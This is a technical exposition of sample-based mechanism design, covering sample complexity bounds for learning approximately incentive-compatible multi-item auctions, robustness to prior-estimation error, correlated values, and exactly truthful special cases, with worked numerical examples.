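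Each group uses each sample once, so its three pairs are independent draws from the true product distribution, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to their average. The average over all nine pairs is the average of the three group averages. If this overall average is off by more than $a$, then more than a fraction $a/2$ of the groups must be off by more than $a/2$, since no group can be off by more than 1. Markov's inequality shows that this is unlikely. More distributions mean more groups, but the calculation is the same, so the bound does not worsen as bidders or items are added.

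*Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions* (2025) extends the idea from one function to a whole class. It shows that if ordinary sample averages converge uniformly over the class, so do averages over recombined samples, with twice the error and a somewhat larger failure probability.

For the auction, revenue is at most $nmLH$ and the proof tolerates an error of $nmLg$. Interim utilities are on a scale of $mLH$, with a tolerance of $mLg$. In both cases the permitted error is a share $g/H$ of the scale. Substituting $a=g/H$ and applying the union bound gives the condition

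$$N\ge\frac{8H^2}{g^2}\left[\ln\frac{4H}{g}+\ln\frac1\delta+\ln n+2m\ln K+nmK\ln(N+1)\right].$$

### From the sample to the prior

Suppose all the estimates are accurate. Write $\hat U_i(t,r)$ for the interim utility of bidder $i$ with rounded type $t$ and report $r$ when rivals' types follow $\hat D$, and $U_i(t,r)$ for the same utility under the true distribution of rounded values. The two differ by at most $mLg$ for every type and every report. Since the mechanism is exactly BIC under $\hat D$,

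$$U_i(t,t)\ \ge\ \hat U_i(t,t)-mLg\ \ge\ \hat U_i(t,r)-mLg\ \ge\ U_i(t,r)-2mLg.$$

Estimation error can thus increase the gain from lying by up to $2mLg$. Moving from rounded types to actual ones can increase it by up to another $2mLg$, for a total of at most $4mLg$.

The guarantee is the same for every type, even one that occurs once in a billion auctions. A bidder's interim utility averages over the rivals' types, so the seller needs data about the rivals and not about the bidder's own type.

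With additive values the bound improves to $3mg$. Rounding down never overstates an outcome's value, so an honest bidder earns at least as much as the rounded type would, and the bound only has to allow for rounding error in the payoff from lying. This may explain an inconsistency in the 2018 version of Gonczarowski and Weinberg's paper, which uses ε for the grid step and gives $3m\varepsilon$ in the algorithm's description but $4m\varepsilon$ in the proof. The 2021 journal version has $4mL\varepsilon$ in both places. It also needs fewer samples, by a factor of roughly $n^2m^2L^2$, because it allows a larger error in revenue.

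### Comparing with an unknown optimum

A mechanism can be truthful and earn nothing, for example by giving everything away, so we must also show that the learned mechanism earns enough. Let OPT be the most profitable IR and $4mLg$-BIC mechanism under the true prior. Since the learned mechanism is optimal under $\hat D$, we can compare it with OPT there. This comparison is useful only if OPT earns about as much under $\hat D$ as under the prior and remains approximately BIC under $\hat D$.

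The count does not establish either condition, because it covers only mechanisms that the oracle might return, and OPT may not be one of them. Adding OPT to the list fixes this and makes the list only one entry longer. The seller cannot compute OPT, but the argument does not require her to. OPT depends on the prior and not on the samples, so the concentration bound applies to it as it would to any mechanism chosen in advance.

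OPT takes unrounded values, so the proof adds a version of OPT that works on the grid. When a bidder reports a rounded value, this version draws a value from the true distribution, conditional on it rounding to the report. It then runs OPT on the drawn values and charges each bidder $mLg$ less than OPT would. A bidder can gain at most $6mLg$ by misreporting under the true distribution of rounded values, and at most $8mLg$ under $\hat D$.

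The learned mechanism must be exactly BIC under $\hat D$, while the grid version of OPT satisfies BIC only with some slack, which may let it earn more revenue. An existing bound limits this extra revenue to $4nmL\sqrt{2Hg}$. The two discounts and the two errors in estimating revenue each add a loss of $nmLg$. Summing these losses gives the revenue guarantee in the theorem.

### What the guarantee costs

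For two bidders and two items with additive values between 0 and 1 and $\delta=0.05$, the condition on $N$ gives these figures:

| Grid step $g$ | Samples per distribution | Bound on the gain from lying | Bound on the revenue loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 428,000 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| 0.01 | 650 million | 0.08 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | $8.8\times10^{11}$ | 0.008 | 0.73 |
| 0.0001 | $1.1\times10^{15}$ | 0.0008 | 0.23 |

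The two items are worth at most 1 each, so no seller can earn more than 2 from honest bidders who never overpay. A guarantee of losing no more than 8.8, or even 2.4, is therefore vacuous. At the finest grid in the table, the loss is at most about 11 per cent of the maximum revenue, but a seller who recorded a million auctions a second would need 35 years to collect the data.

The revenue loss shrinks with the square root of $g$, while the number of samples grows with $1/g^3$. Halving the loss therefore takes at least 64 times as much data. For a target loss of $\alpha$, the bound grows roughly in proportion to

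$$(nm)^7\left(\frac{LH}{\alpha}\right)^6,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. This is polynomial, as the theorem promises, but doubling the number of items at the same $\alpha$ multiplies the requirement by about 128.

Better constants would help only a little. Applying Hoeffding's method to all the groups of recombined samples together, instead of counting bad groups, improves the concentration bound to $2e^{-2a^2N}$, the same as for an ordinary average. The proof leaves out that a liar can lose up to $mLH$ as well as gain that much, which doubles the range of utilities. Correcting for this offsets part of the improvement, and the sample sizes in the table fall to about a quarter of their current values.

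These figures are upper limits on what a seller needs, and they may be far too high. The proof requires accurate estimates of every utility in every mechanism the algorithm could have produced, for the worst possible prior. In the two-bidder auction with a fee, where the seller estimates a single probability, about 18,400 samples kept the gain from lying below 0.01. With two items, the general theorem needs about $4.4\times10^{11}$ samples per distribution to guarantee the same limit. Gonczarowski and Weinberg say they preferred generality to tighter polynomials, so the theorem is evidence of how the requirement grows but is no use for choosing a sample size.

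### The same method with dominant strategies

The method becomes less demanding if the seller asks for approximate DSIC. The oracle then finds the best mechanism in which no type gains more than $2mLg$ by misreporting, whatever the rivals report. Rounding raises this limit to $4mLg$. The guarantee holds with certainty because DSIC does not involve the prior, so an unlucky sample can reduce revenue but cannot break the guarantee.

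The revenue bound improves too. Gonczarowski and Weinberg prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the seller earns at most $4nmLg$ less than with the best exactly DSIC mechanism. The square-root term disappears because the oracle may now use as much slack as the grid version of the optimum needs. In the example with two bidders and two items, a grid step of 0.01 and about 650 million samples keep the loss below 0.16, whereas the Bayesian version gave no useful revenue bound at that step.

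The comparison favours the DSIC version in one respect, because its target is the best exactly DSIC mechanism, which may earn less than the best BIC one. In Yao's example with two bidders and two items, the difference is about 2 per cent, which is small compared with the errors in the table. The learned mechanism also has weaker incentive properties than the exactly DSIC target, and Gonczarowski and Weinberg do not know how much extra revenue approximate DSIC can bring.

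### Where independence enters

Independence keeps the list of mechanisms short, because the number of mechanisms grows exponentially with the number of probabilities the seller needs. A seller who knows that all $nm$ values are independent needs only $nm$ distributions, with about $nmK$ probabilities in total. Without independence, the seller would need a joint distribution over all values, which has about $K^{nm}$ probabilities.

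Gonczarowski and Weinberg work out two cases in between. If a bidder's values for different items are correlated but bidders are independent of one another, the exponent becomes $nK^m$, and the sample bound grows exponentially with the number of items. If items are correlated only in pairs, the exponent is $n(m/2)K^2$, and the bound remains polynomial. For two bidders, ten items and ten grid steps, the exponents compare as follows:

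| Correlation among a bidder's item values | Exponent of $N+1$ |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| In pairs | 1,000 |
| Unrestricted | 20 billion |

Dughmi, Han and Nisan proved in 2014 that learning a near-optimal mechanism can require exponentially many samples when item values are correlated, even for one bidder with additive values. The growth in the unrestricted case is therefore not just a weakness of the counting argument.

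If the seller wrongly assumes that bidders are independent, more data will not correct the mistake. Suppose two bidders each value an item at 2 half the time and at 1 otherwise, but their values match with probability 2/3. The seller estimates each bidder's distribution perfectly, multiplies the two, and charges a fee of 1.5 to anyone who reports 2. A high type's rival is also a high type with probability 2/3, so an honest high type wins with probability 2/3 and earns

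$$2\times\tfrac23-1.5=-\tfrac16.$$

Reporting 1 earns 0, so the misreport gain is 1/6 even with unlimited samples. Recombining samples destroys the evidence that the values move together.

### The optimisation oracle

The sample bound does not limit computing time. When Gonczarowski and Weinberg published the theorem, no efficient algorithm was known for finding a nearly optimal multi-item mechanism, even for a seller who knows the prior exactly. The problem is also large. With two bidders, two items and a grid step of 0.0001, each bidder has about $10^8$ possible types, so there are about $10^{16}$ possible pairs of types.

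A seller can use a weaker algorithm and keep the incentive guarantee. The step from the sample to the prior requires the mechanism to be exactly BIC under $\hat D$ and to come from a list fixed in advance, but not to be optimal. Gonczarowski and Weinberg show that any polynomial-time algorithm that earns a constant fraction of the best revenue for a known prior can replace the oracle. The seller then earns nearly that fraction from samples, also in polynomial time. If the replacement is only approximately BIC under $\hat D$, its misreport gain adds to the $4mLg$.

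They also point to a faster method for the special case of a single buyer who wants only one of many independent items. In 2019, Kothari and colleagues found an algorithm for this case that gets arbitrarily close to the best revenue in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly slower than polynomial time. Combining it with the sampling argument gives a learning algorithm with similar running time.

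### Doing without the list

*Generalizing Complex Hypotheses on Product Distributions* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reaches a slightly better bound without counting mechanisms. It shows that the total variation distance $\tau$ between $\hat D$ and the true distribution is small. The expectation of any function with values between 0 and 1 then differs by at most $\tau$ between the two distributions. This covers every mechanism and every interim utility at once, including those of the unknown optimum, and the oracle no longer has to be deterministic.

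Total variation distance is awkward to calculate for products of many distributions, so they use the *Hellinger distance* $h$. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ on a finite set it is given by

$$h^2(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_t\left(\sqrt{P(t)}-\sqrt{Q(t)}\right)^2.$$

The squared distance between two products is at most the sum of the squared distances between their factors. An empirical distribution over $k$ possible values has a squared distance of order $k/N$ from the truth, so with $d$ factors the total is of order $dk/N$. Since total variation distance is at most $\sqrt2\,h$, an error of at most $a$ requires on the order of

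$$\frac{dk}{a^2}\log\frac1\delta$$

samples. For $n$ bidders and $m$ items, $d=nm$ and $k$ is about $H/g$. With $a=g/H$ this matches the earlier bound, without the factor $\ln(N+1)$, which was between 13 and 35 in the table.

Guo and colleagues also prove that some problems with $d$ factors and $k$ values cannot be solved with fewer than a constant times $dk/a^2$ samples. The hard problem in their proof is artificial, so auctions might be easier. But Gonczarowski and Weinberg infer that a substantially better bound would require a different way of rounding values, a more efficient conversion from approximate to exact truthfulness, or some unknown structure in optimal auctions.

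Such structure does help in narrower settings. For a single item, an auction that is optimal for an underestimate of the bidders' values earns at least as much on the true values as on the underestimate. Guo and colleagues use this property to show that about $n/\alpha^2$ samples suffice to come within $\alpha$ of the best revenue when values lie between 0 and 1. *Strong Revenue (Non-)Monotonicity of Single-parameter Auctions* (2022) gives sharper bounds for more general auctions in which each type is a single number. For one buyer who wants only one of $n$ items, *Learning Optimal Posted Prices for a Unit-Demand Buyer* (2025) finds that about $n/\alpha^2$ samples are necessary and sufficient to learn nearly optimal item prices. Guo and colleagues' best bound for such a buyer is of order $n/\alpha^4$, but their target is the best of all mechanisms, including those that sell lotteries.

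## Learning the prior first and making the mechanism robust to error

Guo and colleagues did not need a list of mechanisms because they bounded the distance between the estimated prior and the true one. Brustle and colleagues build a two-stage method on this idea. The seller first estimates the prior to within a stated distance. She then takes a mechanism designed for the estimate and adjusts it so that it works for every prior within that distance. Because the method separates the statistical problem from the mechanism design problem, she can improve either stage without redoing the other. She does not need samples if she can bound the error another way, for instance when her estimate comes from market research.

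### From distance to misreport gain

The method relies on a short lemma about total variation distance. Let $\hat D$ be the estimate, $D$ the true prior, and $\tau$ the total variation distance between the two distributions of bidder $i$'s rivals' values, $\hat D_{-i}$ and $D_{-i}$. One can draw a profile from each distribution so that the two profiles differ with probability $\tau$. Such a joint draw is called a *coupling*. Suppose, for example, that a rival has value 2 with probability 0.50 under the estimate and 0.51 in truth. Both draws can use the same random number between 0 and 1, with the rival getting value 2 in the first draw if the number is below 0.50 and in the second if it is below 0.51. The two draws then differ only 1 per cent of the time.

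Now fix a type $t$ and a report $r$, and suppose the bidder's utility varies by at most $W$ as the rivals' types change. When the two draws agree, the utilities agree, and otherwise they differ by at most $W$. Writing $\hat U_i$ for interim utility under the estimate,

$$\big|U_i(t,r)-\hat U_i(t,r)\big|\;\le\;W\tau.$$

Under the true prior, the payoff from honesty can therefore be up to $W\tau$ lower than under the estimate, and the payoff from a lie up to $W\tau$ higher. As in Gonczarowski and Weinberg's proof, the two errors add, so a mechanism that is BIC under the estimate is $2W\tau$-BIC under the true prior. With several independent rivals, $\tau$ is at most the sum of the distances for each rival.

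In the two-bidder auction with a fee of $2-\hat p$, the distance between the estimated and true priors is $|\hat p-p|$. An honest high type gets $\hat p$ against a rival with value 1 and $\hat p-1$ against a rival with value 2, so $W=1$. This bidder's interim utility is 0 under the estimated prior and $\hat p-p$ under the true one, which is the largest change the lemma allows. But reporting 1 yields 0 against every rival, so the payoff from lying is the same under both priors. The gain from misreporting is therefore at most $|\hat p-p|$, half the general bound.

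### Types that the estimate leaves out

The lemma assumes that the mechanism has rules for every true type. If the estimate omits a bidder's type, Brustle and colleagues substitute the included type that suits the bidder best, as Gonczarowski and Weinberg do. If every included type would give the bidder an expected loss, they treat the bidder as staying out, and nobody trades. Omitted types are rare when the estimate is good. The estimate gives them probability zero, so their true probability is at most the distance between the estimated and true distributions.

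A substitution that benefits a bidder on average can still make the bidder lose against particular rivals. Suppose an omitted bidder, treated as some included type, receives an item worth 1 against half the rivals and an item worth 0.2 against the other half, and pays 0.4 each time. The bidder gains 0.2 on average but loses 0.2 in the second case. Brustle and colleagues keep the average payment but make each payment proportional to the outcome's value. The expected payment of 0.4 is two thirds of the expected value of 0.6, so the bidder pays two thirds of each outcome's value, which is 0.67 in the first case and 0.13 in the second. The share is never above one, because the bidder would otherwise have stayed out. An honest bidder therefore never loses, so individual rationality holds exactly and ex post, whatever the true prior is.

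Let $\tau_i$ be the distance between the estimated and true distributions of bidder $i$'s type, and let $\rho$ be the sum of these distances over all bidders. As before, there are $n$ bidders and $m$ items with values up to $H$, and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. The theorem converts a mechanism that is BIC and ex post IR under the estimated prior into one that is ex post IR and $2mLH\rho$-BIC under the true prior. When bidders report truthfully, the new mechanism's revenue is at most $nmLH\rho$ below the original's revenue under the estimate. The proof, like Gonczarowski and Weinberg's, omits the losses a bidder might incur by lying. Including them raises the incentive bound to $3mLH\rho$.

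The bound is much looser when revenue is compared with the best possible under the true prior. Take two bidders and two items with additive values between 0 and 1, and an estimate within 0.001 of the truth for each bidder. With the theorem's constants, no type can gain more than 0.008 by lying. But the bound on revenue lost relative to the best exactly BIC mechanism is about 0.52, when the items are worth at most 2 in total. Nearly all of this bound comes from comparing an approximately BIC optimum with an exactly BIC mechanism, the step that also produced the square-root term in Gonczarowski and Weinberg's revenue bound.

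### When values are continuous

Total variation distance is too strict for continuous values. If the estimate puts all its weight on 0.5001 and the true value is always 0.4999, the distance is 1, the largest possible, although the two values differ by only 0.0002. When the true distribution is continuous, its distance from the empirical distribution is also 1, however many samples the seller collects, because the sampled values have probability 1 under the empirical distribution and 0 under the true one.

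*Prokhorov distance* stays small when values shift slightly, as well as when probabilities change slightly. Two distributions are within $\sigma$ of each other if a draw from each can be coupled so that the draws are more than $\sigma$ apart with probability at most $\sigma$. Brustle and colleagues measure the distance between two types by summing the differences in their values for each item. The two distributions in the example are 0.0002 apart in Prokhorov distance.

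The seller cannot use a coupling to convert each actual bid into the matching type under the estimate, because the coupling depends on the true prior, which she does not know. Rounding bids down to a fixed grid also fails. With multiples of 0.1, the value 0.5001 becomes 0.5 and 0.4999 becomes 0.4, so the rounded distributions are still at total variation distance 1.

Brustle and colleagues instead shift the grid by a random amount. If the offset is uniform between 0 and 0.1, a grid line falls between 0.4999 and 0.5001 with probability 0.0002/0.1, or 0.2 per cent. The rest of the time both values round to the same point. In general, let the grid step be $g$. The coupled draws are more than $\sigma$ apart with probability at most $\sigma$. When they are closer than that, a grid line separates them in some coordinate with probability at most $\sigma/g$. The expected total variation distance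 between the rounded distributions is therefore at most

$$\left(1+\frac1g\right)\sigma.$$

The seller can now use the same procedure for every nearby prior:

1. Collect the bids, and then draw a random offset for each item.
2. Round every bid down to the shifted grid. If the rounded estimate omits the result, substitute an included type as described above.
3. Replace each rounded bid with a random draw from the estimated prior, restricted to types that round to it.
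4. Run the original mechanism on these draws, and lower each payment by up to $2mLg$, but not below zero.

The discounts cover the errors from rounding, so honest bidders never lose, whatever the offset. The two rounding steps together add at most $6mLg$ to the gain from lying, and the remaining distance between the rounded distributions adds the rest. The total is at most

$$6mLg+2nmLH\left(1+\frac1g\right)\sigma.$$

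A fine grid makes the first term small and the second large. Brustle and colleagues set $g=\sqrt{nH\sigma}$, which makes the bound grow with the square root of $\sigma$. For two bidders and two items with additive values up to 1, a Prokhorov distance of one in a million limits the gain to about 0.023. A total variation distance of the same size would limit it to 0.000008.

This bound holds on average over the offset, so the seller must keep the offset secret until the bids are in. When a grid line separates 0.4999 from 0.5001, the rounded distributions are at distance 1 and the bound for that grid is useless. A bidder who knew the offset could exploit such a case.

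The paper's losses for additive values, omitting constant factors, are as follows. Here $\tau$ and $\sigma$ bound the distance for each bidder, and the benchmark is the most profitable mechanism that is IR and η-BIC under the true prior.

| Distance | Gain from lying, η | Revenue loss |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, $\tau$ | $nmH\tau$ | $n^2mH\tau+nmH\sqrt{n\tau}$ |
| Prokhorov, $\sigma$ | $nmH\sigma+m\sqrt{nH\sigma}$ | $n\eta+n\sqrt{mH\eta}$ |

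The paper's summary table has $n^2$ instead of $n$ in the first gain from lying, but its theorem and proof give $n$.

### Items whose values depend on one another

If the items are independent, the seller can estimate each item's distribution separately and multiply the estimates. If she does not want to assume independence, she might use the raw sample as her estimate, giving equal weight to each buyer's whole list of values. Dughmi, Han and Nisan (2014) show in *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* that this can fail badly even when the items are independent.

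Their example has one buyer who wants only one of 1,000 items. Each item is worth 1 to the buyer with probability 0.1, 2 with probability 0.0001, and nothing otherwise. Pricing every item at 1 earns almost 1, because nearly every buyer values about a hundred of the items. An auction tailored to the sample prices every item at 2 and, for each sampled buyer who values nothing at 2, also offers a lottery at price 1 over exactly the items that buyer values. This extracts the full value of everyone in the sample, so no auction earns more there. But a new buyer will pay 1 for such a lottery only if they value all of its hundred or so items, which almost never happens. The auction therefore sells only to the 10 per cent or so of new buyers who value some item at 2, and earns about 0.19. In terms of the lemma, the empirical distribution of the sample is at total variation distance almost 1 from the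 true distribution.

*Graphical models* allow values to depend on one another, but only in restricted ways. Brustle and colleagues study two kinds, still assuming that bidders are independent of one another. A *Bayesian network* draws variables in order, and each may depend directly on at most $d$ earlier ones. In a *Markov random field*, the probability of a list of values is proportional to a product of factors that each involve at most $d$ items.

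Every pair of values can be correlated even when $d$ is small. In the paper's example, a buyer's values for an umbrella, sunglasses, skis and a surfboard all depend on the state where the buyer lives, and are independent once the state is fixed. This is a Bayesian network with $d=1$. The seller does not need to observe the state or know which variables depend on which.

For a Bayesian network of $M$ variables with $k$ possible values each, the number of samples that suffices to come within total variation distance $\tau$ is of order

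$$\frac{1}{\tau^2}\left[dM\log M+Mk^{d+1}\log\frac{Mk}{\tau}\right].$$

With ten items, ten possible values and $\tau=0.001$, this bound is about $10^{10}$ for $d=1$ and $10^{18}$ for $d=9$, at which point the network can represent any distribution. For Markov random fields, the bound is polynomial in $M^d$ and $k^d$. In both models the bound is polynomial in the number of items for a fixed $d$ but exponential in $d$, and Brustle and colleagues show that the exponential growth is unavoidable. For continuous values, the model's probabilities must also change smoothly with the values, and the guarantee is in Prokhorov distance.

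This proof also uses a list, but of distributions instead of mechanisms. Brustle and colleagues construct a finite set of candidate distributions that always includes at least one close to the true distribution. They then compare the candidates on the data in a kind of tournament, whose winner is almost as close to the true distribution as the best candidate. The number of samples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. The robustness theorem then turns the winner into a mechanism, so the proof needs no further statistical argument about auctions.

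### The limit for arbitrary correlation

Without restrictions on the dependence between items, every method needs an exponential amount of data. Dughmi and colleagues prove this by bounding how long an auction's description must be. They again consider a single buyer who wants one of $m$ items, now with values between 1 and $H$. For any language for describing auctions, and any $H$ between 1 and $2^{m/400}$, there is a distribution on which every auction described in at most $2^{m/400}$ bits earns at most a fraction of order $1/\log H$ of the best revenue.

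To build this distribution, they draw $2^{m/100}$ types at random from a much larger collection. Each type has its own set of favoured items, and no two sets overlap much. A seller who knows all the types can offer each one a lottery over its own set and collect at least half the buyer's expected value, which is of order $\log H$. An auction with a short description cannot contain a separate offer for each of so many types. It earns about as much from the chosen types as it would from the whole collection, where no auction can earn more than 2.

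If a deterministic procedure turns $N$ samples into an auction, the list of samples is a description of that auction. The list must therefore be longer than $2^{m/400}$ bits for the auction to do better than a fraction of order $1/\log H$.

The constant 400 makes the bound weak for auctions of ordinary size. With 4,000 items, it rules out only descriptions of up to 1,024 bits, but with 20,000 items the limit is about $10^{15}$ bits. The theorem is therefore evidence about growth in the number of items and does not show that ten correlated items are hard. The fraction of revenue in the theorem is also easy to reach. A seller can try the prices 1, 2, 4 and so on up to $H$, charging the same for every item, and choose the one that does best on somewhat more than $H^2$ samples. Dughmi and colleagues show that this earns a fraction of order $1/\log H$ of the best revenue.

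### Correlated bidders and other goals

Makur and colleagues drop the earlier assumption that bidders' types are independent of one another. They also let the designer pursue any goal whose value lies in a bounded range, such as the bidders' total value from the outcome. If that range has width $V$ and the joint distribution of all types changes by a total variation distance of $\tau$, the expected value of the goal under honest reporting changes by at most $V\tau$. The proof uses the same coupling argument as before and needs no assumption about incentives.

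Incentives are harder to handle because a bidder's own type now carries information about the rivals, so the bidder's incentives depend on the distribution of rivals *given* that type. Suppose one bidder in 1,000 has value 3. Under the estimate, this bidder's rival always has value 1, but the rival's true value is always 2. If the estimate is otherwise right, the estimated and true joint distributions are only 0.001 apart, but the distributions of the rival's value given that the bidder has value 3 are 1 apart. The lemma then gives no useful limit on what this bidder can gain by lying.

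Makur and colleagues therefore exempt a share of types. They show that the distance between the estimated and true distributions of rivals, averaged over the bidder's own type, is at most $2\tau$. By Markov's inequality, it exceeds $2\tau/q$ for at most a share $q$ of types. When values and payments are at most $H$ in size and the mechanism is ex post IR, the advantage of honesty over a lie varies by at most $4H$. A mechanism that is BIC under the estimate is thus

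$$\left(\frac{8H\tau}{q},\,q\right)\text{-BIC}$$

under the true prior, for every $q$ above 0. With $H=1$ and $\tau=0.00001$, at least 99 per cent of a bidder's types can gain no more than 0.008. Covering 99.9 per cent of types raises the limit to 0.08. The proof gives slightly more than the definition of (ε,q)-BIC requires, since the same types are exempt for every lie.

The theorem also requires the estimate and the true prior to have the same *support*, or set of possible types. If bidders are independent, every type faces the same rivals, so the seller can work out the best substitute for an omitted type, but if bidders are correlated, the estimate contains no information about the rivals that an omitted type would face. This condition is a serious restriction for a seller with limited data, whose sample may miss some types. Makur and colleagues conjecture that their results can yield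 sample bounds but do not prove any.

If the bidders are independent, Makur and colleagues can remove the exemption by treating each exempt type as the non-exempt type that suits it best. This turns an (ε,q)-BIC mechanism into one that is approximately BIC for every type. A bidder can then gain at most a constant times $\varepsilon+nqH$ by misreporting, and revenue falls by at most $nqV$.

They also consider a seller who designs a mechanism as if the bidders were independent when they are slightly correlated. The mechanism keeps the guarantee with exempt types, and its revenue falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

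$$V\sqrt{n\sqrt{\tau}},$$

where $V$ is the range of possible revenue and $\tau$ the distance between the true prior and the independent one. Even for two bidders and $\tau=0.0001$, this is 14 per cent of $V$ before the constant. The bound is therefore informative only when the correlation is extremely weak.

Stronger correlation can give bidders a substantial incentive to lie. In the earlier example of a seller who wrongly assumed independence, two bidders' values matched with probability 2/3, and a high type gained 1/6 by lying. The true joint distribution is 1/6 away from the independent one, and so is the distribution of the rival's value given a high type. The basic lemma, applied to that conditional distribution, limits the gain to 1/6, which the example attains.

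### Compared with optimising on the sample

Gonczarowski and Weinberg's method starts from independent draws from the true prior and relies on the short list of mechanisms that such data could produce. Brustle and colleagues' method needs only an estimate of the prior and a limit on its error. For independent items, polynomially many samples again suffice, as in Gonczarowski and Weinberg's theorem. The method can start from any mechanism that is BIC under the estimate, even one that earns only a fraction of the best revenue, and the procedure that finds this mechanism can be randomized. The guarantee covers all nearby priors at once, so it also applies if the market shifts a little after the seller collects her data.

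This flexibility depends on knowing how far the estimated prior may be from the true one, and the seller may not know this. Statistical theory bounds the distance with high probability if she uses samples, but with market research she has to judge it herself, and she will not learn from the auction whether she was right. If the true distance is ten times what she assumed, the bound on the gain from lying is ten times as large under total variation distance and about three times as large under Prokhorov distance.

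The approach through Prokhorov distance also needs far more data than Gonczarowski and Weinberg's. The number of samples needed to estimate independent item values grows as $1/\sigma^3$, while the gain from lying shrinks only as $\sqrt\sigma$. Halving the gain therefore takes about 64 times as many samples, compared with about eight times for Gonczarowski and Weinberg. In the example with two bidders and two items, their bound guarantees a gain of at most 0.023 with about 35 billion samples per distribution, while the Prokhorov approach needs on the order of $10^{19}$.

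A seller with samples of independent values can avoid this loss by rounding both the samples and the live bids to the same fixed grid. The empirical distribution of the rounded samples then approaches the rounded prior in total variation distance, so the basic lemma applies directly, as in Guo and colleagues' argument. The random grid is for estimates in which the values themselves may be slightly wrong, because no fixed grid is safe for these.

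## Settings in which a learned mechanism can be exactly truthful

An error in the estimated prior gives bidders a reason to lie only if their incentive constraints depend on the prior. A single bidder's constraints do not, and with several bidders the seller can avoid the dependence by using only DSIC mechanisms. In both cases, estimation errors reduce revenue but do not affect truthfulness. If bidders have only a few possible types, the seller can also make a learned BIC mechanism exactly truthful by occasionally running another mechanism in which lying leaves a bidder worse off.

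### One bidder and a price cut

With a single bidder, there are no rivals' types to average over, so BIC and DSIC are the same condition. Any mechanism for one bidder amounts to a menu of outcomes and prices. If the seller lets the bidder choose from this menu, the bidder does best by choosing according to their true values, regardless of the data used to build the menu.

Letting bidders choose from a learned menu can reduce revenue. Suppose a learned mechanism assigns a bidder two paintings for 1.00, while its menu also offers the first painting alone for 0.50. The bidder values the pair at 1.200 and the first painting at 0.705, so the pair gives a utility of 0.200 and the single painting 0.205. The gain from misreporting is only 0.005, but a bidder who is free to choose takes the single painting, and the seller collects 0.50 instead of the calculated 1.00.

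Gonczarowski and Weinberg trace the remedy to the computer scientist Noam Nisan, around 2005. The seller multiplies every price by $1-\sqrt\varepsilon$ and then lets the bidder choose. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ this is a 10 per cent discount. The pair now costs 0.90 and leaves the bidder a surplus of 0.300, while the single painting costs 0.45 and leaves 0.255, so the bidder takes the pair. The discount takes 0.05 more off the pair than off the single painting, which outweighs the 0.005 advantage the single painting had before.

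The general proof compares the same two quantities. Let $e$ be the option that an ε-BIC mechanism assigns to the bidder, $f$ any other option, and $p_e$ and $p_f$ their original prices. Before the discount, $f$ was better than $e$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Cutting all prices by a share $s$ adds $s\,p_e$ to the utility from $e$ and $s\,p_f$ to the utility from $f$. The bidder can therefore switch to $f$ only if

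$$s\,(p_e-p_f)\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p_f\ge p_e-\frac{\varepsilon}{s}.$$

Whatever the bidder chooses, the payment is at least $(1-s)(p_e-\varepsilon/s)$. Setting $s=\sqrt\varepsilon$ and averaging over the bidder's types gives

$$\text{new revenue}\;\ge\;(1-\sqrt\varepsilon)\,(\mathrm{Rev}-\sqrt\varepsilon),$$

where Rev is the original mechanism's revenue under honest reporting. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and Rev = 1, the seller keeps at least $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. Lower prices also preserve individual rationality.

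The best guarantee comes from $s=\sqrt{\varepsilon/\mathrm{Rev}}$, which is close to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ when revenue is about 1. If Rev is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, setting $s=\sqrt\varepsilon$ gives a 10 per cent discount and guarantees only 89.9, whereas a 1 per cent discount guarantees 98.01.

In Gonczarowski and Weinberg's learning algorithm, the $\varepsilon$ for a single bidder comes only from rounding values to a grid, because there are no other bidders to misjudge. If the item values are independent, adding the discount gives an exactly truthful mechanism with nearly optimal revenue from polynomially many samples. The proof does not carry over to several bidders, because when some of them change their choices, the others no longer face the distribution for which the seller set the prices.

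### One number per bidder

When each type is a single number, Myerson's optimal auction is DSIC even if the seller computes it from a wrong prior. The auction gives each bidder a *virtual value*,

$$\varphi_i(v)=v-\frac{1-F_i(v)}{f_i(v)},$$

where $F_i(v)$ is the probability that bidder $i$'s value is at most $v$ and $f_i$ is the density. The item goes to the bidder with the highest virtual value, or to nobody if all are negative. The winner pays the lowest value with which they would still have won.

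Truthfulness requires two things. The allocation must be *monotone*, so that a higher report never lowers the bidder's chance $x_i$ of winning, and payments must follow the *payment identity*

$$p_i(r,t_{-i})=r\,x_i(r,t_{-i})-\int_0^r x_i(z,t_{-i})\,dz.$$

For a bidder of type $t$, substituting this payment into the utility shows that honesty beats a report of $r$ by

$$\int_r^t\big[x_i(z,t_{-i})-x_i(r,t_{-i})\big]\,dz.$$

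If $r<t$, monotonicity makes the bracket nonnegative. If $r>t$, the bracket is at most zero and the limits of integration are reversed, so the result is again nonnegative. The inequality holds for every $t_{-i}$, and $F_i$ does not appear in it. The seller only has to ensure that each estimated virtual value never falls as the bidder's value rises. Where the raw estimate falls, a standard step called *ironing* replaces it with an average.

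Suppose the first bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the second's is uniform between 0 and 2. Their virtual values are $2v-1$ and $2v-2$. If the bidders truthfully report 0.8 and 1.35, the second wins with a virtual value of 0.7 against 0.6, and pays 1.30. A seller who wrongly believes that the second bidder's values go up to 2.2 uses $2v-2.2$ instead. The first bidder then wins and pays 0.75, so the mistake costs the seller 0.55. But the second bidder still can't gain by overstating their value, because they would have to report at least 1.40 to win and would then pay 1.40 for something worth 1.35 to them.

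Rounding bids to a grid also preserves exact truthfulness when each bidder's type is a single number. Gonczarowski and Weinberg point out that in this case their algorithm's rounded allocation is still monotone and its payments still satisfy the identity, so the auction is exactly DSIC, even though the rounding makes it appear only approximately so.

Without any restriction on the prior, no number of samples is enough to guarantee the seller near-optimal revenue. Cole and Roughgarden give the example of one bidder who values the item at $M^2$ with probability $1/M$ and at 0 otherwise. A seller who knows $M$ earns $M$ on average, but if $M$ is much larger than the number of samples, almost every data set consists entirely of zeros.

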